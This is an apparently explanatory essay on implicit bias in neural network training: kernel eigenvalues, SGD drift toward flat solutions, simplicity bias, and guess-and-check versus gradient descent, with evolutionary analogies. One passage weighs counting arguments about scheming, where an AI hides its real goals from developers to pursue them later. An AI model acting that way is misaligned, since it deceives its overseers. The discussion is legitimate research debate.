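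If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, each of two patterns of error shrinks at its own rate, which is an eigenvalue of K. After time t, the fraction of a pattern that remains is e^(−eigenvalue × t).

| Pattern of error | Eigenvalue | Remaining after time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both prices too low by the same amount | 1.8 | 3% |
| one price too low and the other too high by the same amount | 0.2 | 67% |

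The model quickly learns that both baskets are more expensive than it predicted, but takes nine times as long to learn that one is more expensive and the other cheaper. If both baskets held 1 kilogram of apples, every entry of K would be 1 and the eigenvalues would be 2 and 0. The second pattern would never shrink, because the model cannot learn different prices for identical baskets.

A small eigenvalue therefore biases training against a pattern, and an eigenvalue of zero prevents the network from learning it while K stays constant. Jacot and colleagues proved that K has no zero eigenvalues for infinitely wide networks with at least two layers if the training inputs are all different and have length 1, and if the network's nonlinear function is not a polynomial. Such a network eventually learns every pattern, but an engineer may stop training long before it learns the slowest ones. Stopping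 early can be useful if those patterns are mostly noise.

Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, worked out which function a wide network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons computes after training. Once the data are adjusted by a straight line, training fits all the points by changing the initial function as smoothly as possible. The trained network's function typically differs from this ideal in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width roughly halves the difference.

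The measure of smoothness depends on the distribution of the starting values. With suitable uniform distributions, bends count equally everywhere in the range of the data, and the change is a cubic spline, a standard smooth curve through a set of points. With standard normal distributions, a bend at an input of 2 counts 25 times as much as an equal bend at 0, so the starting values, rather than the training data, bias the network toward bending near 0.

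### Comparison with Lande's equation

The kernel equation closely resembles Lande's equation for the response to selection. In both, multiplying the direction of steepest improvement by a matrix gives the direction of change.

| | Evolution | Training |
|---|---|---|
| equation | Δz = Gβ | df/dt = −K∇L |
| what changes | average traits | outputs on the training examples |
| direction of fastest improvement | β | −∇L |
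| matrix | G, from heritable differences among individuals | K, from the slopes of one network's outputs |

The matrices have similar side effects. Suppose the model's price for the first basket is 1 euro too low and its price for the second is correct. The prices should change in the proportion (1, 0), but they start to change in the proportion (1, 0.8). The price of the second basket rises until it is about 34 cents too high and then slowly returns to the correct value. Limb width followed the same course when selection favoured longer limbs at the current width.

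However, K is more like the M matrix of new mutations than like G. G summarises differences among individuals in a population, and training has no population. K describes how the outputs would change if the parameters did, so it measures variability rather than variation. If an engineer gave every parameter a small, independent random change, the variances and covariances of the outputs would be proportional to K.

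Training has no inheritance either. A network simply keeps its changed parameters, so there is no distinction between heritable and other variation.

G changes because the population evolves, while K changes because the network's parameters do. Consider a network that multiplies its input by two weights and must learn to return its input unchanged. For an input of 1, K is w₁² + w₂². If the weights start at 0.1 each and end at 1 each, K rises from 0.02 to 2, so the network learns a hundred times as readily at the end as at the start. If both weights start at zero, K is zero and the network never learns.

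In larger networks, the changes in K reflect the learning of features, the internal quantities from which a network computes its output. Vardi notes that a constant kernel does not capture feature learning, which seems crucial to the success of deep learning. A forecast from the initial K can therefore be wrong for an ordinary network, much as a forecast from a single G often holds for only one generation.

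### Drift among solutions

With squared loss, ordinary gradient descent stops once it reaches a solution. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a few examples at a time, may keep moving. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analysed this movement under label noise, where each step adds a random error to the correct output. In this setting, the parameters drift slowly among the solutions in a definite direction.

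The network with two weights shows how this works. For an input of 1, any weights with w₁ × w₂ = 1 give the correct output. Let g be the error at one step, including the noise, and η the step size. The step changes w₁ to w₁ − ηgw₂ and w₂ to w₂ − ηgw₁. Squaring both and subtracting gives

new (w₁² − w₂²) = old (w₁² − w₂²) × (1 − η²g²)

The error appears only as a square, so the sign of the noise doesn't matter. Small upward and downward errors cancel out in their effect on the output, but both bring the weights closer together in size.

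Suppose the weights start at 2 and 0.5, the step size is 0.01 and the noise is randomly +1 or −1. After 7,000 steps the weights fluctuate around 1.5 and 0.66, and after 28,000 steps around 1.06 and 0.95. The drift ends near (1, 1). With half the step size, the drift would take about four times as long, because its speed is proportional to the square of the step size.

Li, Wang and Arora proved that label noise generally moves the parameters towards flatter solutions, where small parameter changes raise the loss less. The noise reduces the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness equal to the sum of the loss's curvatures with respect to each parameter. In the example, the trace is w₁² + w₂², and it falls from 4.25 to about 2. Guy Blanc and colleagues had earlier found the same tendency but could follow it only over short distances.

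The drift in this example has no effect on predictions, since the product of the weights stays close to 1. In other models, drift can greatly improve predictions. Li, Wang and Arora studied a linear model that stores the weight of each input as a difference of two squares, u² − v². A weight of 3 could be stored as 103 − 100 or 3 − 0. When all inputs are +1 or −1, the drift lowers the sum of the squares, which first replaces pairs like 103 − 100 with pairs like 3 − 0 and then favours solutions with a small total absolute weight. If the correct answer depends on only a few inputs, those solutions tend to ignore the irrelevant ones.

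For example, suppose that only 10 of 10,000 inputs matter. Gradient descent with label noise needs a number of training examples proportional to 10 × ln 10,000, or about 92, while ordinary gradient descent from very large starting values needs a number proportional to 10,000. With 1,000 examples, the expected squared error of ordinary gradient descent from such values is still at least 90 per cent of that of a model that always predicts zero.

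This drift is the closest counterpart in training to Arthur's developmental drive. The loss is the same along the whole set of solutions, so neither improvement on the training data nor a barrier that closes off other solutions can explain the movement. Without noise, the parameters would stay where they are, which gives the drift the natural baseline that Salazar-Ciudad found missing from developmental drive.

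The drive depends on the noise, however. If the labels have no noise and a model fits every example exactly, each example's error is zero and even stochastic gradient descent stops. If the noise instead consists of equally strong random changes to all the parameters, the parameters wander among the solutions and tend to lower the product of the curvatures rather than their sum.

Noise can come from the data themselves. *Learning the identity* (2026) also describes a model with two weights whose product should be 1, but there the correct outputs are partly random, so the average loss cannot fall below 1. The solutions form two separate curves, one with positive weights and one with negative weights. Stochastic gradient descent drifts slowly along one curve without crossing to the other, and it ends at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on the starting point. Training therefore involves both a drive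 along each curve and a restriction on moving between them.

Drift can also turn into a restriction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reviews evidence that gradient noise pulls parameters towards zero, so that some neurons vanish or become redundant. In deep linear networks, the noise cannot reverse this simplification. If both weights in the example above were zero, every training example would give a slope of zero, so label noise could not move them, though independent random changes to the weights could.

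Most engineers now use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain stochastic gradient descent. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) proved in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that Adam also drifts towards flatter solutions under label noise, but it lowers the sum of the square roots of the curvatures, not the sum of the curvatures themselves. Suppose one solution has curvatures of 4 and 0, and another has 1.5 and 1.5. The sums are 4 and 3, so stochastic gradient descent favours the second solution. The sums of the square roots are 2 and about 2.4, so Adam favours the first.

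Because Adam tends to concentrate the curvature in a few parameters, it should do well when only a few inputs matter. Li, Wen and Lyu confirmed this in experiments with simple linear networks, where Adam found the correct solution from less data. It had no such advantage when the correct answer was a table of numbers with a simple overall structure but not necessarily many zeros. Their proof brings the theory closer to ordinary practice, but it assumes that the loss is smooth and that training has already come close to a connected set of solutions.

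An explicit penalty on the size of the parameters can produce similar movement. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that when the penalty is small, a network that starts at zero loss stays close to the set of zero-loss solutions during training. In the fruit model, a small penalty would slowly move the prices from (1, 3) almost to (2, 1), even without noise. Engineers often use such penalties, so a researcher who sees a network drift among solutions has to rule them out before attributing the drift to implicit bias.

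## Does the preference come from gradient descent or from the network?

The theorems about gradient descent describe which solution training reaches, but not how much of that result is due to gradient descent. A network's architecture may make some functions far more common than others among the parameter settings that fit the data. Any method that finds a fitting setting would then tend to find those functions. As with embryos, whether gradient descent is biased depends on what we compare it with.

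### Four baselines for one neuron

Suppose a single artificial neuron predicts whether a shop is open from whether it is a weekday and whether it is raining. Each input is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts "open" if the total is positive. The shop was open on a rainy weekday and a dry weekday, and closed on a rainy weekend. Two rules fit these observations, "open only on weekdays" and "closed only on rainy weekends", but they give different predictions for dry weekends.

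If the two weights and the constant come from independent standard normal distributions, the probability of every possible rule follows from geometry.

| Kind of rule | Example | Number of rules | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| depends on at most one input | open on weekdays | 6 | 10.8% |
| treats one of the four combinations differently | closed only on rainy weekends | 8 | 4.4% |
| depends on whether the inputs match | open on rainy weekdays and dry weekends | 2 | 0 |

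*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls the relation between parameter settings and the functions they produce the parameter-function map. It corresponds to the genotype-phenotype map. In this neuron, the map makes the simplest rules more likely and two others impossible.

With the usual classification losses, gradient descent eventually reaches the widest margin from any starting point, so here it always arrives at "open on weekdays". Whether this counts as a bias depends on the baseline it is compared with.

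| Compared with | How often the baseline gives "open on weekdays" | Bias of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| all fitting functions equally likely | 50% | towards this rule |
| random parameters that fit | 71% | towards this rule, but less |
| coordinate descent | 100% | none |
| gradient descent from another start | 100% | none |

The result also depends on when training stops. About 15 per cent of random starting points already fit all three observations. If an engineer stops training as soon as the predictions are right, training never changes those starting points, so 71 per cent of them give "open on weekdays", the same share as in random sampling.

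### Random parameters favour simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They sampled up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

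Some functions came up again and again, although almost certainly none would have come up twice if all were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed a law in which the second most common function is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If the law holds for every function, the most common one has a probability of about 1 per cent, and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because 10 billion samples cannot measure probabilities far below one in 10 billion.

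The frequent functions were all simple. To measure simplicity, the researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and estimated how much a compression method could shorten it. They related probability to complexity by a general bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, and K(f) estimates the length of its shortest description. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, every extra bit of description halves the maximum probability the bound allows. The sampling experiment shows that this network favours simple functions. The bound alone does not prove such a preference, since a complex function could have a low maximum without any simple function being common.

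One reason for the preference for simple functions is that they leave more of a network unused. Suppose each weight can be only −1, 0 or 1. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect, so if it has ten incoming weights, all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways of setting them give the same function. A function that needs only a few neurons leaves many others whose incoming weights can vary like this without changing it.

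Valle Pérez and his co-workers found a similar relation in a larger image network that labelled 1,000 photographs. *Neural Redshift*, by Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, cites evidence that even untrained language models are biased towards simplicity.

### How strong the preference has to be

Even if random parameters produce each simple function more often than each complex one, they may not produce simple functions more often overall, because there are far more complex functions. Each extra bit of description roughly doubles the number of functions, so ten extra bits multiply it by about 1,024. If each of the more complex functions is 1,024 times less likely than each simpler one, random parameters produce the two groups about equally often. If each is only 32 times less likely, random parameters produce the more complex group about 32 times as often.

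In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; journal version 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether this difference affects learning. They used a ten-layer network with the same seven inputs, but replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. In such a network, larger random weights weaken the preference for simple functions. They varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8, trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the rest.

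When the correct function was simple, networks that started with large weights made many more mistakes than those that started with small weights. They still favoured simplicity: the researchers estimated that random large weights produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, and stochastic gradient descent did not make up for it. When the correct function was very complex, networks did poorly whether they started with large or small weights. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

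The researchers also discarded all functions above a chosen complexity. The higher this limit was, the more mistakes the unbiased learner made. For the network with small weights, the limit made little difference as long as it was high enough to allow the correct function.

This is good evidence that the preference for simplicity helps networks learn simple functions. It is weaker evidence about the architecture, because the runs with small and large weights used the same architecture and optimiser. The difference came from the distribution of starting values, which determines both which functions random parameters produce and where gradient descent begins.

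### The same preference in evolution

Camargo and Louis also study evolution. With Iain Johnston and others, they argue that before selection acts, mutations produce simple phenotypes far more often than complex ones. Valle Pérez and his colleagues report that the bound they applied to networks also predicts how often random RNA sequences fold into different shapes. Johnston and colleagues say the preference for simplicity makes symmetrical arrangements much more likely in protein clusters.

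Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakarina Mundorf responded that brains are asymmetric, which may be useful to the animal. Johnston and colleagues saw no reason to disagree. They noted that even protein clusters deviate slightly from perfect symmetry, partly because perfect symmetry would force chemical bonds into unnatural angles. They also distinguished simplicity from symmetry. The branching of lungs and blood vessels, for example, can follow a simple repeated rule without being symmetrical.

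The exchange doesn't refute the claim about mutations, because a form that rarely arises can still spread. But it does show that simplicity alone is a poor guide to which forms survive. Johnston and his co-authors predicted that early forms in a lineage should be simpler than later ones, and that random mutations should tend to make structures simpler. The second prediction is the better test of their view, because a lineage that starts out simple has more room to gain complexity than to lose it, whatever mutations favour.

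Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compare training to "the arrival of the frequent", a model of evolution in which populations reach RNA shapes roughly in proportion to how often random genotypes produce them. The odds for rare useful mutations similarly depend on how often each arises. If training works similarly, gradient descent should find each function about as often as it would turn up if we drew parameters at random and kept only those that fit the data.

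### Trained networks and random networks

To test this, Mingard and colleagues trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and was trained on 10,000 images until it classified all of them correctly. The researchers treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible.

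Nobody could guess parameters that fit 10,000 images, so researchers instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random parameters. It let them calculate what such networks would predict if they fitted the training data. They drew a million samples from the Gaussian process and trained a million networks.

The trained and random networks gave very similar results. The trained networks misclassified 1.88 per cent of the test images on average, and the random ones 1.61 per cent. The two groups shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the random ones. A few dozen functions accounted for 90 per cent of each group. The two groups also matched well for several other optimisers, architectures and datasets, including one of film reviews.

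A linear model makes the agreement less surprising. In the fruit model where two apples and a pear cost 5 euros, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting prices. If those prices are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the end points have exactly the same distribution as random guesses drawn the same way that happen to fit the total. Gradient descent therefore adds no bias relative to guessing, although it is much faster. If every run starts at zero instead, all runs end at 2 euros per apple and 1 euro per pear, while the guesses remain scattered around those prices.

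The agreement was much weaker when the researchers gave 20 per cent of the training images random labels. The trained networks then misclassified 13.4 per cent of the test images, compared with 5.8 per cent for the random networks. The functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3 per cent of the random networks, but only 24.3 per cent of the trained ones. The researchers attribute this to a weaker preference among the functions that fit the random labels, which lets the optimiser affect the outcome more.

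Even with correct labels, the optimiser's settings affected the error. With Adam, using 512 images per step instead of 32 raised it from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent. Mingard and his co-authors call such differences second-order effects. This is reasonable in comparison with a random function, which would get half the images wrong, but an engineer would care that the error more than doubled.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) object that the Gaussian process assumes infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. The comparison is also limited to two classes and small test sets, because the number of possible functions doubles with every additional test image.

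### Counting functions or counting parameters

The digit experiment also shows how much a prediction can depend on whether one counts functions or parameter settings. Of the 10³⁰ ways to label the 100 test images, only about one in 10²⁵ has three mistakes or fewer. If all functions were equally likely, one would expect about 50 mistakes. Counting parameter settings instead, with the Gaussian process as an estimate, gives an expected number between one and two, close to what trained networks made.

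A similar choice affects an argument about scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals from its developers so that it can pursue them later. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of such arguments. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect Y. In the version that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed in a report, there are more possible schemers because they can have many different goals, while non-schemers must have benign ones.

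*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects this argument because similar reasoning about functions would predict that neural networks overfit, and they often do not.

Suppose 1,000 scheming goals and one benign goal would all produce the same behaviour in training. If all the goals are equally likely, scheming is almost certain. But if as many parameter settings produce the benign goal as would produce 10,000 scheming goals, the benign goal is ten times as likely as all the scheming goals together. If only as many produce it as would produce 100 scheming goals, scheming is ten times as likely. Counting goals therefore can't show how likely scheming is without an estimate of how many parameter settings produce each goal. A general preference for simplicity can't show this either, since a scheming goal might also have a short description.

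Some participants agreed that it is a mistake to treat all goals as equally likely, but thought a looser form of the argument still provided weak evidence. Others replied that networks avoid overfitting only because engineers have learned to prevent it, whereas nobody yet knows how to prevent scheming. The experiments with random networks weaken this reply, because those networks often do well without any training technique that prevents overfitting. But engineers chose the architectures, partly because they worked. Belrose and Pope's comparison is a good reason to distrust a bare count of goals, but it is not evidence that scheming is unlikely.

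### Guessing until a network fits

A more direct way to isolate the effect of gradient descent is to find real networks without it. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks with several gradient-free methods. The simplest, guess and check, draws random parameters until a network fits all the training data. With few training examples, these methods reached accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the implicit bias of gradient descent is not needed to explain why networks do well on new data.

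Guess and check is practical only for very small training sets. A random function matches 16 yes-or-no labels about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 labels about once in 4 billion.

For larger networks, researchers can use another optimiser as the baseline. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that an image network did far better on new data than a linear model, whether it was trained with any of 11 gradient methods or either of two other optimisers. This makes it unlikely that any single optimiser is responsible for the preference, but different optimisers may share a bias, so their agreement does not prove that the preference comes from the network.

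Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison between stochastic gradient descent and guess and check, and found that the result depended on the starting weights. They trained 2,000 small image networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from sevens using 16 examples. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 study, stochastic gradient descent got 83.6 per cent of new images right and guess and check got 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, which are smaller in larger layers, stochastic gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

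Multiplying all the weights in a layer of these networks by the same positive number does not change which class has the higher output, so the scale of the weights has no effect on guess and check, but it does affect gradient descent. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the labels are right, the loss and its slopes are tiny, and training almost stops before it can widen the margin. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check. Although these already fit the training data, further training almost always improved their accuracy on new images.

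This is strong evidence that gradient descent contributed something in these tasks. It also shows that the earlier comparison used a version of gradient descent that had little chance to contribute. However, the tests covered only pairs of classes and at most 32 training examples.

### Wider and deeper networks

Changing a network's size can help separate the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's. If both methods improve equally in a larger network, the improvement probably comes from the architecture. If only gradient descent improves, the optimiser must be involved.

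When Peleg and Hein made networks wider, the accuracy of gradient descent improved but that of guess and check stayed about the same. The chance that a random network fitted the training data did not change either. When they made networks deeper, guess and check got worse, and gradient descent got worse or stayed the same. They therefore attributed the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture. They did not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with more data.

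Chiang and his co-workers compared networks with the same loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights, and concluded that width also helps random networks. Peleg and Hein instead adjusted for how strongly the output responds to changes in the input, and found that accuracy at a given loss fell as width increased. Changing the adjustment reversed the result. Average accuracy needs no such adjustment, so it is better evidence here.

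*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) examines width and depth mathematically in matrix factorisation, where a model reconstructs a table with a simple structure from a few measurements by multiplying together several smaller or larger tables of parameters. For instance, the number of ice creams each shop sells each month might be roughly the shop's size times a factor for the month. A model that learns this pattern can fill in missing months.

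They proved that as such a model becomes wider, guess and check eventually does no better than ignoring the training data. With two layers, each entry is a sum of many random products, and in a very wide model the entries become nearly independent, so fitting the known sales gives almost no information about the missing ones. Gradient descent still does well, so good predictions here depend on it. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

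Depth has the opposite effect. For a linear model with suitably scaled random weights, guess and check provably improves with depth until its predictions are perfect. This result differs from what Peleg and Hein found in their image experiments, so neither width nor depth has the same effect in all networks.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for random ReLU networks. Suppose a small network with width w and depth d can explain the data. If a larger network with width W and depth D has random parameters that fit n examples, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most roughly proportional to

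wdWD/n

For example, suppose the small network has a width of 10 and a depth of 3, and the large one has a width of 1,000 and a depth of 10. The numerator is then 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million parameters. Doubling the large network's width doubles the numerator but roughly quadruples the number of parameters. A large random network can therefore learn from far fewer examples than one would expect from its size, though the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

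This result is compatible with the failure of very wide matrix factorisation. If W grows while the number of examples stays fixed, the bound eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Madhow and Wang's theorem shows that random networks can do well without an optimiser, but not that gradient descent adds nothing.

### How much credit gradient descent deserves

In the experiment with zeros and sevens, choosing at random among all functions that fit the training data would give about 50 per cent accuracy on new images. Choosing random network parameters that fit the data raised this to 82.8 per cent, and well-initialised gradient descent raised it to 96.3 per cent. Measured by accuracy, the network accounts for about 33 percentage points of the improvement and gradient descent for 13.5. Gradient descent's contribution looks much larger if we count errors, because it eliminated nearly four-fifths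 of the random networks' mistakes.

Neither proportion applies to networks in general. With 10,000 digit images, the random networks were slightly more accurate than the trained ones, while in very wide matrix factorisation only gradient descent did better than chance. The starting weights also affect both sides of the comparison, since they determine which functions random sampling finds and how far gradient descent moves.

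The evidence suggests that much of the broad preference for simple functions comes from the architecture and the distribution of starting weights. Gradient descent appears to produce the further improvement from wider margins, including most of the benefit of using wider networks in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The optimiser also causes the drift among equally good solutions under label noise, because this drift happens after the network already fits the data.

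Researchers can measure these contributions more directly than biologists can measure developmental bias. Salazar-Ciudad doubts that any embryo could vary in every direction, but researchers can give a network random parameters and see what it computes. Random parameters that fit a large training set are hard to find, however. For large networks, researchers have to rely on approximations or on comparisons between optimisers, so they cannot infer from the small experiments what share of the steering in large networks is due to gradient descent.

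## Steering or blocking: what each predicts about training

Training reaches some solutions far more often than others, whether because of the architecture, the optimiser or both. This bias could come from steering, which makes a disfavoured solution rarer or harder to reach but still possible, or from blocking, which makes it impossible to reach. An ordinary training run cannot distinguish the two, because it ends at a favoured solution either way. Telling them apart requires trying to make training reach a solution that it normally does not.

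### Soft biases and restriction biases

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) distinguishes a soft inductive bias, which is a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, from a restriction bias, which limits the solutions a model can represent. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, have a restriction bias. Their designers removed many of a general network's connections and forced others to share the same values, so that the network treats an object the same way wherever it appears in the image. A soft version would keep all the parameters and penalise departures from this pattern.

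Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many terms, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, trained with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ²

where γ is greater than 1. High powers of x remain available, but they cost more than low ones.

A model with two terms, ax + bx², illustrates this. Suppose the data are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). Every model with a + b = 1 passes through both. If γ is 10, the penalty is 10a² + 100b², which is lowest when a is about 0.91 and b about 0.09, so the curve is almost straight. Now add a third point at (2, 4). Only a = 0 and b = 1 fit all three points, so a model that has to fit the data becomes the curve x², although the penalty rises from about 9 to 100. If the engineer had allowed only straight lines, the model could not have learned this curve from any amount of data.

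Wilson compared a degree-15 polynomial that had such a penalty with an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial and a degree-2 polynomial. On three problems of varying complexity, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every amount of data. He also describes networks with a soft preference for treating rotated molecules alike. They did as well as networks that had this as a strict rule, and much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

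He concludes that restriction biases are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. This is advice for model designers, and it does not establish which kind of bias gradient descent has. The polynomial's preference also comes from an explicit penalty, so it is not an implicit bias.

### What a preference costs in data

Wilson uses an old theorem from learning theory, the countable-hypothesis bound, to explain why a soft bias can be enough. Before seeing the data, someone gives every function the model might compute a prior weight P, with the weights adding up to 1 at most. If the loss on each example is between 0 and 1, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

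expected loss ≤ training loss + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. The square root is a penalty for choosing a function with a small prior weight. The table gives its size for δ = 0.05, so the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

| Prior weight of the function | Penalty with 10,000 examples | Penalty with 700,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
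| 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

The second function has an extremely small weight, but 70 times as much data gives it the same guarantee that the first function had with 10,000 examples. More data never helps a function with zero weight. Arthur's terms for developmental bias do not capture this difference between a tiny weight and zero, even though it determines whether more data can help.

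But the prior is a tool of analysis and need not describe the bias of gradient descent. Wilson points out that the theorem holds for any prior fixed in advance, even one that training does not use. If a function's penalty is infinite, the theorem guarantees nothing about it, but training may still reach that function, and it may even predict well. The guarantees can be informative for real networks. For example, researchers proved that, with at least 95 per cent probability, a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6 per cent of a standard set of images. This result shows that training found a function with a short description, but not whether it could have found a different one.

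### The rival predictions

To find out what training can reach, researchers have to put pressure on it.

| What changes | Steering predicts | Blocking predicts |
|---|---|---|
| more data, time or pressure | training reaches the disfavoured solution, at a cost | training still fails while the stated conditions hold |
| a different task | learning is faster where the bias matches the task and slower where it does not | learning fails on every task that needs an excluded solution |
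| the conditions themselves | the cost rises or falls | failure can turn into success |

Blocking is easier to refute than steering, because a single success shows that a solution was not blocked under those conditions. A failure is compatible with both hypotheses, since the solution may have needed more training than the run allowed. The butterfly breeders' failure to separate the colours of two eyespots was ambiguous in the same way. The case for blocking therefore needs a proof or a known mechanism as well as failed attempts.

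A claim that training cannot reach a solution is informative only if it specifies which of the data, starting values, step size and architecture stay fixed. An engineer with enough freedom to change all four can produce almost any function.

### Reaching solutions that training usually avoids

One form of the blocking hypothesis is that large networks do not overfit because training can reach only simple functions, whatever the architecture could represent. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a network limited in this way should be unable to fit labels unrelated to the images, so its training error should stay high.

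Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) had already tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. With unchanged training settings, several kinds of network still fitted the training data perfectly or almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was about 10 per cent, as expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

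Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. When only some of the labels were random, training slowed as their share grew, and the error on new images rose steadily. Steering predicts gradual effects like these. The networks' success in fitting random labels also refutes the idea that training can reach only simple functions.

One result looks more like blocking than steering. AlexNet, an older image network, fitted random labels when trained without a penalty on the size of its parameters, but failed to converge with the penalty. Two other kinds of network fitted random labels even with the penalty, so the failure was specific to AlexNet with that penalty, and a weaker penalty might have removed it.

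Training on random labels does not show whether a network could end at a poor solution when a good one also fits the data. No simple function fits random labels, so the network has to memorise them.

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) found that training can produce a network that fits its training images but does poorly on new ones, if the starting values are bad enough. They made several copies of each training image, erased random pixels in each copy and gave it a random label. They trained a network on these copies, then trained it again on the original images with the correct labels. The table gives the accuracy on new images for an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Every version fitted the correct training labels perfectly or almost perfectly.

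| Training on the correct labels | From random starting values | From the bad start |
|---|---|---|
| plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| with altered copies of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| with a penalty on parameter size | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| with momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| with altered copies and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Plain stochastic gradient descent could therefore reach a solution that made almost three times as many mistakes as the usual one. From the bad start, it moved only about 0.2 times the size of the final parameters, compared with about 0.95 times from random values. In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, and these deep networks seem to have behaved similarly.

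This is strong evidence against a block on poor solutions. It also shows that steering by plain stochastic gradient descent can be weak, because it did not pull the network out of a bad region even though much better solutions existed. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation, such as penalties and altered images, matters far more than people had thought. Zhang and colleagues had called it neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. The two findings are compatible, because plain training already did fairly well from ordinary starting values, and regularisation mattered most when the start was bad.

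However, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first can help a network learn a second set of images, although under some conditions it hurts because the later layers become too specialised. The second set in those experiments contained new images, whereas Liu and his colleagues reused the same images, so their network had to replace labels it had already memorised.

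### A bias that suits some tasks

Steering also predicts that the same bias will help on some tasks and hurt on others. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, tested this with kernel regression, which gives the same predictions as a very wide network whose kernel stays constant during training. The kernel divides any function into patterns, each with an eigenvalue, and patterns with larger eigenvalues take fewer examples to learn. A task therefore needs less data when more of its correct answer lies in the patterns with large eigenvalues, a property the researchers call task-model alignment.

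The researchers compared two tasks, telling handwritten zeros from ones and telling eights from nines. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar for both sets of images. But the correct answer for zeros and ones lay more in the patterns with large eigenvalues, so the error on that task fell faster as they added data. Their formula predicted both learning curves closely. Telling eights from nines was still learnable, but it took more examples.

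Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, proved that no kernel can make every function easy to learn. They define a function's learnability as its overlap with what the kernel predicts after training on it. For the kernel's own patterns, learnability runs from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (fully learned). When the loss has no penalty on large solutions, the learnabilities of any complete set of functions that do not overlap with one another always add up to the number of training examples.

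According to an approximate formula from the same work, a pattern with eigenvalue λ has a learnability of λ/(λ + κ), where κ is set so that the learnabilities add up to the required total. Suppose a kernel has 10 favoured patterns with an eigenvalue of 9, 90 disfavoured ones with an eigenvalue of 1, and a few excluded ones with an eigenvalue of 0.

| Pattern | Learnability with 54 examples | Learnability with 80 examples |
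|---|---|---|
| favoured | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| disfavoured | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| excluded | 0 | 0 |

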